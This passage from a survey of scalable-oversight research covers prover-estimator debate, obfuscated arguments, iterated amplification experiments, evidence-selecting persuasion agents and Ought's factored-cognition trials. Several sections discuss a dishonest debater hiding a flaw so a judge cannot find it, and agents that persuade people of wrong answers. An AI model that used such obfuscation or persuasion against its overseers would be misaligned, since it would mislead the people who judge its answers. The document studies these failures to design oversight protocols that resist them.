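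Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept recursion and changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, proposes an answer and breaks the argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. He only states how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is yes.
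2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She can also say that it is about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim. In each round, the rules compare Bob's new probabilities with the one he gave for the claim above. Alice gains if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.
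5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes grow every round, so this one counts most.

In the tree with 1,024 leaves, obfuscation no longer helps Alice. She has hidden one false leaf, and neither player knows where it is. At the first split, Bob says that one of the two claims is false and gives each a 50% chance of being false. After ten splits, his probability that the remaining leaf is false is 1/1,024. If Alice says he is too pessimistic about it, she gains 1/1,024 in the 1,023 cases where the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 in the one case where it is false, so her average gain in the last round is zero. To gain on average, she would have to know something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

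Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain minimum reward against any Bob, provided she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of them. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can keep her average reward below what she would earn by being honest. From these results they derive a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. In this equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

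The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has two weaknesses. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him by using the true answers to correct him at each step, which nobody could do in practice. Training would have to find him another way. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

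The two players must also have similar knowledge. A reader of a forum post on the protocol asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the players should be the same or similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Another reader asked about judges with a consistent bias. Irving agreed that this could break the scheme and called it a big issue.

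### How much can rest on one step

Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that it is not too delicate. An argument is ρ-stable if its main conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A low ρ means that errors in the details have little effect on the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two-thirds of published studies. Errors would have to remove a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all studies, to overturn the majority. If someone picks this quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is overturned every time. The argument therefore has ρ = 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

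A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable. With *q* necessary steps, ρ equals *q*, because each step can fail in a different case and any one failure ruins the conclusion. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ*ᵈ* in a tree of *d* levels, compared with about *qᵈ* for blind search. The saving could be enormous for the drug studies, but there is none for the kind of argument that caused trouble in the physics debates, because ρ equals *q* there.

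If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, the protocol rejects her conclusion even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to err, and argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. They suggest handling mathematics separately, using proofs that a computer can check. An earlier version of their paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who then joined the project found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

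### Barnes's reply

Before the correction, Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol to other alignment researchers in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They acknowledged that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

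Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked why. He argued that the protocol kept dishonest arguments from winning, so the remaining problem was that some honest ones would lose too. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem, since anyone can defeat obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The problem posed in the 2020 post was how to tell them from honest arguments that look the same. She understood the new protocol's stability condition to exclude any argument in which errors can accumulate.

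Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable for two reasons. First, it might rarely arise in practice. She thought it plausible that her own recipe fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together. Second, the honest players in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find things a model could know without having a short, stable argument for them. She mentioned Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without any examples of translations.

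She also hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, the debaters can use mathematical concepts to judge a proposed lemma quickly, but they have no similar way to tell which range contains a factor. Such a protocol would let the judge trust some long and delicate arguments. Irving agreed with her assessment.

### A limit on better rules

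Two later works take up the theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for guarantees with a single prover and no opponent, and cites obfuscated arguments as one of debate's limitations. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep two debaters and simplify the rules. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

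In one example, Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her. If the true majority is against her, she must be lying about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking one of her supporting papers at random. If she claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he would instead object that her argument is too sensitive to an error in a single paper.

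With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full tree has 970,299 leaves. If every step has ρ = 4, Bob's chance of reaching a lie in one debate is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose a lie. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. The 2025 protocol's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions, and its designers had believed this was unavoidable.

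Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but not any pattern in how they reach them. This bears directly on Barnes's objection, because in the binary tree with one false leaf, ρ is 2 at every level, and any such protocol needs on the order of 2¹⁰ queries. New rules alone can't make the search faster. The debaters would need to use further structure in the problem or in human judgement, such as the concepts Barnes hoped a protocol could detect.

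### Tests with language models

Researchers have run many debates between language models since 2020, but mostly to test whether debate helps a weaker judge answer questions from standard datasets. Such a test can succeed without either debater attempting an obfuscated argument. Irving wrote in 2025 that the follow-up experiments had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem, and that too little empirical work had therefore examined it in detail. He hoped to build datasets designed to make the problem appear.

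Pfau suggested one such dataset. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge would have to decide, without seeing the proof, whether it used a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also valid, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural for a textbook. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like here, so the dataset would be a demanding test of whether stable arguments are available.

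To test the prover-estimator idea in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend having one model propose and defend a solution while a second looks for flaws and estimates how likely each step is to be true. The estimates could come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words "true" and "false", or from asking it the same question many times. The second model would receive several training updates for each update to the first, so that the first always faces an opponent adapted to its current strategy.

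The July 2026 version of their paper still lists such experiments as future work. It also warns that training may tend towards obfuscation in some settings, citing as evidence the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020.

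## Small neural networks that answer by decomposition

Iterated amplification works poorly when an overseer divides a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Christiano and colleagues avoided this in the first experiment on the method, published in 2018, by choosing five textbook computer science problems and writing a correct way to divide the questions in each. They then tested whether a neural network could learn to answer the questions from an overseer that could do little more than divide them.

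### Five tasks and a hand-written overseer

In each task, the network X receives a set of facts, such as the connections in a graph, and questions about them. The overseer H is a hand-written program that picks the subquestions and combines the answers. H never sees all the facts together, but it can look up single facts, such as whether two points are directly connected, and these lookups are always correct. X answers the other subquestions.

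The table describes the tasks at full size. The last column shows how many times the researchers called the overseer program during training.

| Task | Facts | Question | How the overseer divides it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A reordering σ of 64 items | Where does item *x* end up after *k* applications of σ? | Apply σ half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | 64 definitions, many of the form *x* = *f*(*y*, *z*) | What is the value of *x*? | Find the values of *y* and *z*, then look up *f* | 6,000 |
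| Union find | 64 points in separate trees, each with one labelled point | What is the label in *x*'s tree? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way connections | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first point on the path and ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each six-digit binary string | What do the values for all strings matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

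To find the first point on the path, the shortest-path overseer asks X for a candidate and gets a second either from X or by looking up a random neighbour of *x*. If only one candidate is really next to *x*, the overseer keeps it. If both are, it asks X for their distances and keeps the closer one. (The published rule measures these distances from the wrong point, apparently by mistake.) Early in training, X's suggestions are useless, so the random neighbours provide the first good moves.

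Training follows the usual loop of iterated amplification, with the program as overseer instead of a person. A second network, H′, learns to imitate the program's choices and then works through many more questions with X's help. The system saves the answers, and X learns to give them without using subquestions. These processes run at the same time.

X receives no feedback on whether an answer is right. Training starts with problems of size 8 and moves to larger ones whenever X can predict at least 85% of the saved answers. This threshold measures X's agreement with answers it helped to produce, so a network that was consistently wrong could meet it.

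### Raising a permutation to the 13th power

Permutation powering is the easiest task to follow by hand. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 back to 1, and leaves 6 where it is. The question is where item 1 ends up after 13 applications, written σ¹³(1). The overseer knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, it uses the second rule with *k* = 6:

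1. It asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
2. It asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 5.
3. It looks up σ(5), which is 3, and gives 3 as the final answer.

X must already be able to apply σ six times. It learned this from exchanges in which the overseer asked it for σ³ twice. It learned σ³ from exchanges with three lookups and no help from X. X therefore learns powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

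Halving saves no work if the overseer breaks every question down to single lookups. The two requests for σ⁶ concern different items, so each needs its own six lookups, and σ¹³ takes 13 in total, as many as applying σ one step at a time. Training X is what saves work, because once X can apply σ 31 times in a single answer, the overseer can answer a question about σ⁶³ with two questions to X and one lookup.

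Errors can accumulate as the powers increase. If X gets 99% of the questions about powers 2 and 3 right, copies its training answers perfectly, and makes independent mistakes, the overseer will be right about 98% of the time on powers 4 to 7, because it needs two correct answers. For powers 32 to 63 it needs 16, and its accuracy falls to 85%. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version of this. X was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was a little less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. But X kept improving on the low powers, and accuracy on the higher powers then improved too.

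### Almost as fast as learning from correct answers

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained networks on the same tasks by ordinary supervised learning, giving them the correct answer to every question. Amplification also solved the tasks, with what they call "at worst a modest slowdown". It needed somewhat more training steps. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X have to produce each answer before X can learn from it. Another machine produced these answers in parallel, so training took no more time.

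Amplification needed much less outside help than supervised learning, which used tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification called the overseer program at most 24,000 times in any task. Dividing a question is a simpler skill than answering it, so H′ can learn it from few examples. Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to hold for realistic tasks, although they thought these would need far more examples, and perhaps a good language model to imitate the overseer.

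Training could have failed, because X's training targets change as X improves, and a network that trains on its own answers can reinforce its own mistakes. The researchers used an average of X's recent versions to answer the subquestions, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. Both methods also needed to start with small problems to learn in a reasonable time. With these precautions, X learned to give correct answers in all five tasks without an outside measure of correctness.

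### What the overseer already knew

The overseer couldn't have answered the large questions efficiently on its own, but its rules defined the right answer to each one, so X would answer correctly if it followed them correctly at every level. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment therefore didn't show whether people can divide up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they do it.

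Each question was also a short string of symbols with only one meaning, so a subquestion had the same meaning for X and the overseer. In the physics debates, even the phrase "its displacement" had two meanings. The researchers also chose the mix of training questions so that every subquestion the overseer might ask would come up often enough for X to learn it. In a real application, someone would have to work out in advance which subquestions people will ask.

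A year later, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019) that they knew of no published implementation of iterated amplification besides that of Christiano and colleagues. They pointed out that Christiano and colleagues had trained a new network for each task, and that each overseer divided a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. A question about a transit system, by contrast, breaks down into different kinds of questions, about costs, passengers and construction. Evans and colleagues proposed training one model on many types of decomposition, starting with school mathematics. They warned that people's usual ways of solving problems were unlikely to provide the most useful decompositions, so researchers would have to find better ones and train experts to use them.

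Evans and colleagues also explained how amplification can fail even with a perfect overseer. To multiply 384 by 19, a model can split the product into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single digits and tens are left. In a training step called distillation, the model must then learn to give the product without splitting it. A small network can't do this for large numbers, even if it trains on correct answers. A tree of questions can contain exponentially many steps, and no training method can always compress them into a single pass through a network. They took some encouragement from AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go that compresses a huge search in a similar way and plays far better than people, though not perfectly.

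### Choosing sentences to persuade a reader

In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) also tested debate, using trained models and ordinary language. The players in the 2018 digit game were a search program, and they revealed pixels that had no meaning on their own. Here, the agents quoted sentences from a text. The questions came from two collections of English reading exams for Chinese students: RACE, which has written passages and four possible answers per question, and DREAM, which has dialogues and three possible answers. The teachers who wrote the exams made the wrong answers plausible, so an agent could usually find something to quote for any of them.

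The judge was a model trained to answer the questions from whole passages. The strongest judges used BERT, a language model from Google, and reached 61% to 69% accuracy. Each possible answer had its own agent, which tried to pick the sentence that would most raise the judge's probability for that answer. Some agents searched by testing every sentence on the judge. Others were BERT models trained to predict the judge's outputs. Training them required those outputs but not the correct answers.

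Perez and colleagues then showed people the question, the possible answers and one of the chosen sentences, but not the passage. The table shows the percentage of the time people picked the answer that the sentence was meant to support, for 100 questions from each collection.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
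| No sentence shown | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search agent, smaller BERT judge | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search agent, larger BERT judge | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

The agents were about as persuasive as people who chose sentences for the same purpose. This is a good result because the agents were trained only to persuade a model, and they might have exploited quirks that people don't share. On RACE, the learned agent in the table persuaded people more often than the search agent that queried the same judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that the search agent sometimes found sentences that fooled the model but meant little to people. Such sentences are hard to predict, so a learned agent can miss them.

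Perez and colleagues emphasise that right answers are easier to support. On RACE, their learned agent succeeded 74.6% of the time for right answers and 31.1% for wrong ones. But people who saw no sentence already favoured the right answer by more than three to one over any particular wrong answer. The agent's sentence added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones, nearly doubling the success rate for wrong answers. The DREAM results better support the idea that truth has an advantage, because there the larger BERT search agent added 36 points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones.

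In another test, each answer's agent chose one sentence, all at the same time, and a person picked an answer based on the combined selection. People saw about a fifth of each passage. With the best agents, they answered 73.2% of the RACE questions and 83.8% of the DREAM questions correctly, compared with 82.3% and 93.0% when they read the full passages.

The agents couldn't respond to one another's choices, and it is unclear how much the competition between them helped. Showing the sentences most similar to the question, with no agents, gave 69.7% and 79.1%. The best agents beat this by four or five points, but they were the best of several, and some of the others scored below it. With 100 questions per collection, differences of this size could be due to chance. The best agents on RACE also used simple word matching instead of BERT.

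A more persuasive agent could also make the judge less accurate. On DREAM, the search agent that used the larger BERT model was the most convincing overall, but people who saw the sentences it chose for all the answers were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for people who saw the smaller model's choices. Perez and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater success at convincing people of wrong answers.

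In a third test, pairs of agents competed over several turns, picking sentences from a passage for a model judge to read. The judge had trained on passages of about 10 sentences and was right 44.1% of the time on full passages of about 30. When it read only the sentences the agents had picked, its accuracy rose to 50.2%. With random sentences it was 44.7%, so shorter text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

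Perez and colleagues say that selecting evidence can be seen as a form of debate, and their tests with several agents share its basic structure. Rival agents see the whole text, and a judge who sees only part of it picks an answer. But the agents can only quote, so they can't make a false claim, challenge one, or explain why a quotation is misleading. Each learned agent also trained by predicting the judge's reaction to single sentences, not by playing against other agents. The single-sentence test is closer to consultancy, since the judge hears from only one agent.

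### GPT-2 and Complex Web Questions

In 2019, Ought tried having a model divide up questions in ordinary language, which neither of the experiments above did. It did this alongside its work with human participants, partly to estimate when models could take over from them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a system built on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. The system split a question into subquestions, looked up each one on Google and combined the results. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in the Complex Web Questions dataset.

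*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced the ComplexWebQuestions dataset to test decomposition. One example asks which city hosted Euro 2012 and is the birthplace of the author of *Without End*. A search for the author gives two names, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski. The system looks up both birthplaces, Cardiff and Lviv, and keeps Lviv because it is also in the list of host cities, so the extra name doesn't affect the answer.

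Ought gives no comparison figure, but Talmor and Berant give several. Their system's first answer was correct for 20.8% of the test questions when it sent each question whole to the search engine, and for 27.5% when it split the questions first. People working under a time limit answered 63.0% correctly.

A few months later, Talmor and Berant (2018) reported in *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* that variants of the same question had ended up in both the training set and the test set, because they had made several complex questions from each simple one. A model could learn that "1980" and "Pakistan" go with Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq without working out the answer. After they repartitioned the dataset to prevent this, their original system scored 25.9% when it split each question into simpler ones, and an improved system scored 34.2%.

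Ought's 30% thus falls between the scores of the two systems that Talmor and Berant had tested more than a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because Ought doesn't say which version of the dataset it used or how it scored the answers. It also doesn't report how the system did without splitting questions, so the contribution of splitting is unknown. In Talmor and Berant's tests on the corrected development set, splitting added seven points when the part of the system that reads the search results had been trained on other data, but only half a point when that part had been trained on whole questions from this dataset.

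Some of the questions were also faulty in ways that decomposition could not fix. *KG-RAG* (2024), a paper on a later question-answering system, gives the example "Who was the leader of France from 1079 until 2012?" The original question was about a politician who led France in 2012 and took office after 1979, but a worker garbled it while rephrasing it.

Ought also collected questions that call for a numerical estimate, such as how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a species of frog. A person would estimate the volumes of the frog and of one cell, then divide the first by the second. GPT-2 could learn from such examples only after Ought put them into a rigid format, with a line for each quantity and a formula at the end. Even then, its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time on held-out questions. This may understate its ability, since a different way of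 breaking down a problem can be just as good.

To find out how many human examples such training would need, Ought measured how the model's error fell as the dataset grew. It confirmed an earlier finding that each time the error halves, the data needed grows by the same factor, and that this factor depends on the task. If the factor is 10, cutting the error to a quarter takes 100 times as many examples. These measurements helped Ought settle on the rigid format. Ought described the results on both kinds of question as "initial (weak) evidence" that training language models to decompose questions might work.

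In 2025, a small model trained to split the questions in one dataset could still reproduce almost none of the reference decompositions in another, partly because datasets divide questions in different styles. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, so their failures are weak evidence of how well the best current systems can decompose a question.

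## Programming in ten-minute relays and answering questions in trees

The neural networks in the amplification experiment learned from decompositions that the researchers had worked out in advance. Ought wanted to know whether people could find such decompositions themselves, for problems that no single worker had time to understand. In the second half of 2018, it ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments. For half of those hours, programmers took ten-minute turns at the same puzzle, and for the other half, people answered a question by sending subquestions to one another.

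### A programming game by email

The relay was Buck Shlegeris's idea. In 2017, the year before he co-wrote the first paper on iterated amplification, he suggested trying out Christiano's proposal as a game:

1. A game master picks a hard programming problem and emails it to the first player.
2. The player has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive.
3. New players continue in this way until one of them solves the problem.

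Shlegeris's example starts from 345³, which is 41,063,625. Rearranging its digits gives two other cubes, 384³ and 405³. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can form exactly five cubes, counting itself. He didn't know how to solve this and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he gave himself a 75% chance of solving it in five hours.

He imagined the players keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might think of three approaches and add four tasks, one to investigate each approach and a fourth to read the results and pursue the best approach. Other players might spend their turns shortening what earlier players had written.

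Shlegeris wondered how much slower relay programming would be than one person working without interruption. He thought it would depend on the length of a turn, since the game would be impossible with ten-second turns and fairly easy with two-week turns. He also thought it would depend on the task, and guessed that the front end of a web application would take him less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces because the steps come in an obvious order.

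### Forty problems and four solutions

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led the experiment and built its web application. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One of the easier ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for code, and each left after ten minutes. The relay ended when the website accepted an answer, so nobody had to judge whether a solution was right.

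In its December update, Ought reported that 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts at 40 problems. They solved four of the problems. The organisers' final count was 103 players and 48 hours, with no more problems solved.

The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. Even at 90 minutes each, one person could solve about 31 problems in 47 hours. This comparison is unfair to the relay, because 15 of the 40 problems had fewer than five attempts, so those relays stopped after 40 minutes at most, and some players couldn't have solved the problems alone. Ought hadn't given the same problems to people working alone, so it concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than individuals. The organisers omitted the "probably" in the opening summary of their account and wrote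 that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone.

Four of the relays show how differently they could go:

| Problem | Length of the relay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Unsolved, with steady improvements to the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 turns | Unsolved, with an answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved because of a bug in one line |

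Players nearly solved A Scoop of Blancmange, a question about the area under a curve, but the count of four solutions excludes it, just as it excludes a relay that players abandoned after one turn.

In the problem Pandigital Step Numbers, players had to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits had appeared in a number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished, after nearly seven hours of work in total. A programmer working alone could have spent an hour looking for it, but each relay player had only ten minutes and had to start by learning what the program was supposed to do.

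### Where the ten minutes went

One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, leaving no time even to tidy the notes for the next person.

The same player made the most progress when someone had left a step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. For one puzzle about primes, the step left in the notes was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which could be done in ten minutes. This is decomposition in Ought's sense, because someone who had never seen the puzzle could have written the test. Debugging was harder to separate from the rest of the problem, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

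The number of players a relay needs rises steeply as the notes get longer. Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of work and each player spends one minute of a ten-minute turn writing notes. If reading takes five minutes, four are left for work, and ten players can finish. If reading takes eight minutes, only one is left and the relay needs 40 players, and if it takes nine, no time is left for work and the relay never finishes.

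To help with this, players crossed out dead ends and put labels in square brackets so that later players could tell which notes to skip. In at least one document, they agreed to spend some turns only on organising the notes. Ought also recommended writing tests for each part of the program and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from those that needed more definition. Ought didn't measure whether any of this helped.

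A good player also had to resist trying to solve the problem. Ought observed that a relay does best when each person makes a small contribution and leaves the next one in a better position, and that players usually needed several attempts to get used to this. Most didn't get that many. They were also mostly strangers to each other, so they couldn't be confident that the code they inherited worked.

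Ought began organising fixed teams to address these problems, but later decided to stop the relay. Goldhaber thought it had provided little evidence about factored cognition in general, since the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. He felt he had learned more about how to design such software.

### Chains and trees

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls an arrangement like the relay "iteration". With three workers, it looks like this:

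f(*x*) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

H is a human worker with a short time limit, and *x* is the problem. The innermost H goes first, knowing only the problem and that two more workers will follow. Each later H receives the problem, the number of workers remaining and the previous worker's partial answer.

Ought calls a tree of subquestions "recursion". A relay player sees the original problem and everything earlier players left behind, while a worker in a tree sees only one question, any notes on it, and the answers to its subquestions. Workers don't have to read ten pages of history, but whoever asks a subquestion must include everything needed to answer it. People can also work on separate branches at the same time.

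In *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought chose recursion for its planned system because a tree can imitate a chain more easily than the reverse. A worker who wants a relay can make some progress and then ask a single subquestion, "Continue from these notes."

When people answer questions in a tree, a person who asks a subquestion has to wait for the answer. They might keep thinking about the problem in the meantime, which would defeat the time limit. Ought's preferred solution was to give the original question to a different person once the answer arrived. That person would know only what was on the screen, so workers would depend on one another's notes, as they do in a relay.

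A mistake near the top of a tree is especially harmful because nobody comes afterwards to correct it. If the person who combines the last few answers does it badly, the final answer is wrong. Ought considered keeping every question open for revision. Each question would start with the answer "I don't know", and workers would improve that answer in small steps. Each change to an answer would mark the questions that depended on it as out of date. This would combine the tree with something like the relay's repeated corrections.

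### Multiplying 351 by 5,019

Ought's own example of a tree is a multiplication:

1. The first worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5,019?"
2. The worker asks for 300 × 5,019, and a second worker answers 1,505,700.
3. The first worker asks for 50 × 5,019, and a third worker answers 250,950.
4. One more 5,019 is left, so the first worker asks for 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019. A fourth worker answers 1,761,669.
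5. The first worker gives this as the final answer.

The second worker doesn't know that the product is part of a larger product. The method as described so far works only if every question fits on one screen. It couldn't sort a list of a million items, because the first worker couldn't receive the list.

Ought solved this with pointers, labels that stand for hidden text. If the first worker puts the two numbers in square brackets and asks "What is [300] × [5,019]?", the second worker sees "What is #1 × #2?" The second worker can open #2 and read 5,019, or leave both numbers hidden and pass one on in a new question, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?"

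A pointer can contain other pointers. To summarise a novel, for example, a worker opens the first pointer and finds one sentence and a second pointer to the rest of the book. The second pointer opens to another sentence and a third pointer. Nobody has to read the whole novel, and a worker can hand over the unread part as easily as a single word. But the workers still have to decide which sentences matter and how to combine them into a summary.

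### Repeating a person's earlier choices

Ought's *Patchwork*, built in 2018, is a command-line program that implements this system. A user can do four things with a question: ask a subquestion, write on a scratchpad, open a pointer or reply. Answers to subquestions also arrive hidden, so a user can pass an answer on to another subquestion before anyone has worked it out, and has to wait only when opening it.

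Hiding text also lets the program reuse people's work. Suppose the question is whether the list *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* is in alphabetical order. The user sees "Is the list #1 sorted?", compares the first two items, and asks whether the rest of the list is sorted. On the screen, that subquestion looks the same as the original question, although its pointer leads to a shorter list. Patchwork matches the two screens and repeats what the user did the first time. If the user could see the whole list, every screen would be different and the program couldn't reuse the earlier actions.

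This assumes that a person would always do the same thing when shown the same screen. The program also couldn't handle a question that nobody could answer, and might produce a new one such as "What is 7 × [I can't answer that question]?" It had no budgets to limit how many subquestions a user could ask. Ought expected users to find bugs and thought the design was probably not powerful enough for the full system.

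Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote a successor called Affable. He used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. According to Ought, after someone worked through two short expressions by hand, Affable could evaluate all later ones automatically, including some whose evaluation never finishes. A finite number of human choices can therefore automate any algorithm, provided that someone already knows the algorithm, as Elkins did. If such a system fails on a hard question, it is because people working in short turns couldn't find a suitable method, and Affable's success doesn't make that less likely.

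### Reading exams in ninety-second pieces

The tests with groups of people used Mosaic, the web application. In July 2018, Ought planned to have about five people share a tree while a human manager handed out the questions. It hoped to learn how much harder the work is when the workers are really isolated than when one person does every step. Managing the questions by hand was harder than expected, so the developers wrote a scheduler to do it.

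In November and December, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of them, the group answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A participant usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

One person needs five to ten minutes for such a question. Ought estimated that a group using decomposition needed at least one to two hours, or at least six times as long, but didn't say whether this meant elapsed time or total labour. The groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time for each one, but it didn't test this.

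It also did not report how many of the finished answers were correct, or how much the isolation itself hurt performance. The isolation was probably incomplete. One session had five exam questions and at most ten people, and each part took only 90 seconds, so the same person would often have worked on several parts of the same tree. Participants also discussed strategy in a chat.

The sessions changed how Ought designed its experiments. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought decided to limit how much they could read and write, perhaps to 400 characters, instead of how long they could think. Participants also needed shared rules, such as whether to use all the time allotted to a question or return what was left, but they hadn't yet agreed on any that everyone followed.

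To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no limits, to answer the subquestions that were clearly easy to decompose. This left the informative parts of the tree to the other participants, but it also meant that a correct final answer depended partly on people with full information.

Ought called this work exploratory and reluctantly summed up factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It suspected that exam questions had not yet tested the really difficult part of the problem.

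### From producing answers to checking them

In the relay and in Mosaic, participants split up the work of producing an answer, which Ought calls factored generation. In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants split up the work of checking an answer. In Ought's example, which asks for the nouns in a sentence, a participant in factored generation has to list them all, while a participant in factored evaluation has to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

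One reason for the change was that Ought found any interesting task required an extremely large tree. Oracles could answer the questions in most of the branches, but then someone had to choose which branches to leave to the other participants. The most demanding way to choose is to appoint an adversary who wins by finding a branch where decomposition fails. With an expert supplying answers and an adversary looking for their weakest point, this setup already has most of what factored evaluation needs.

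Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or a trained model could already answer a question well, Ought saw no reason to rebuild the answer from small pieces, as long as people could judge whether it was good. Judging answers this way would allow the use of ordinary machine-learning systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow.

The remaining reason is that factored generation produces training examples that don't show which mistakes are worse, and no model imitates them perfectly. Suppose the correct list of nouns is "dog, cat, garden", and one model leaves out "garden" while another adds "quickly". The correct list alone doesn't determine which model did better, so training also requires a measure of the distance between answers. Factored evaluation compares the two answers directly, and the result can serve as a reward.

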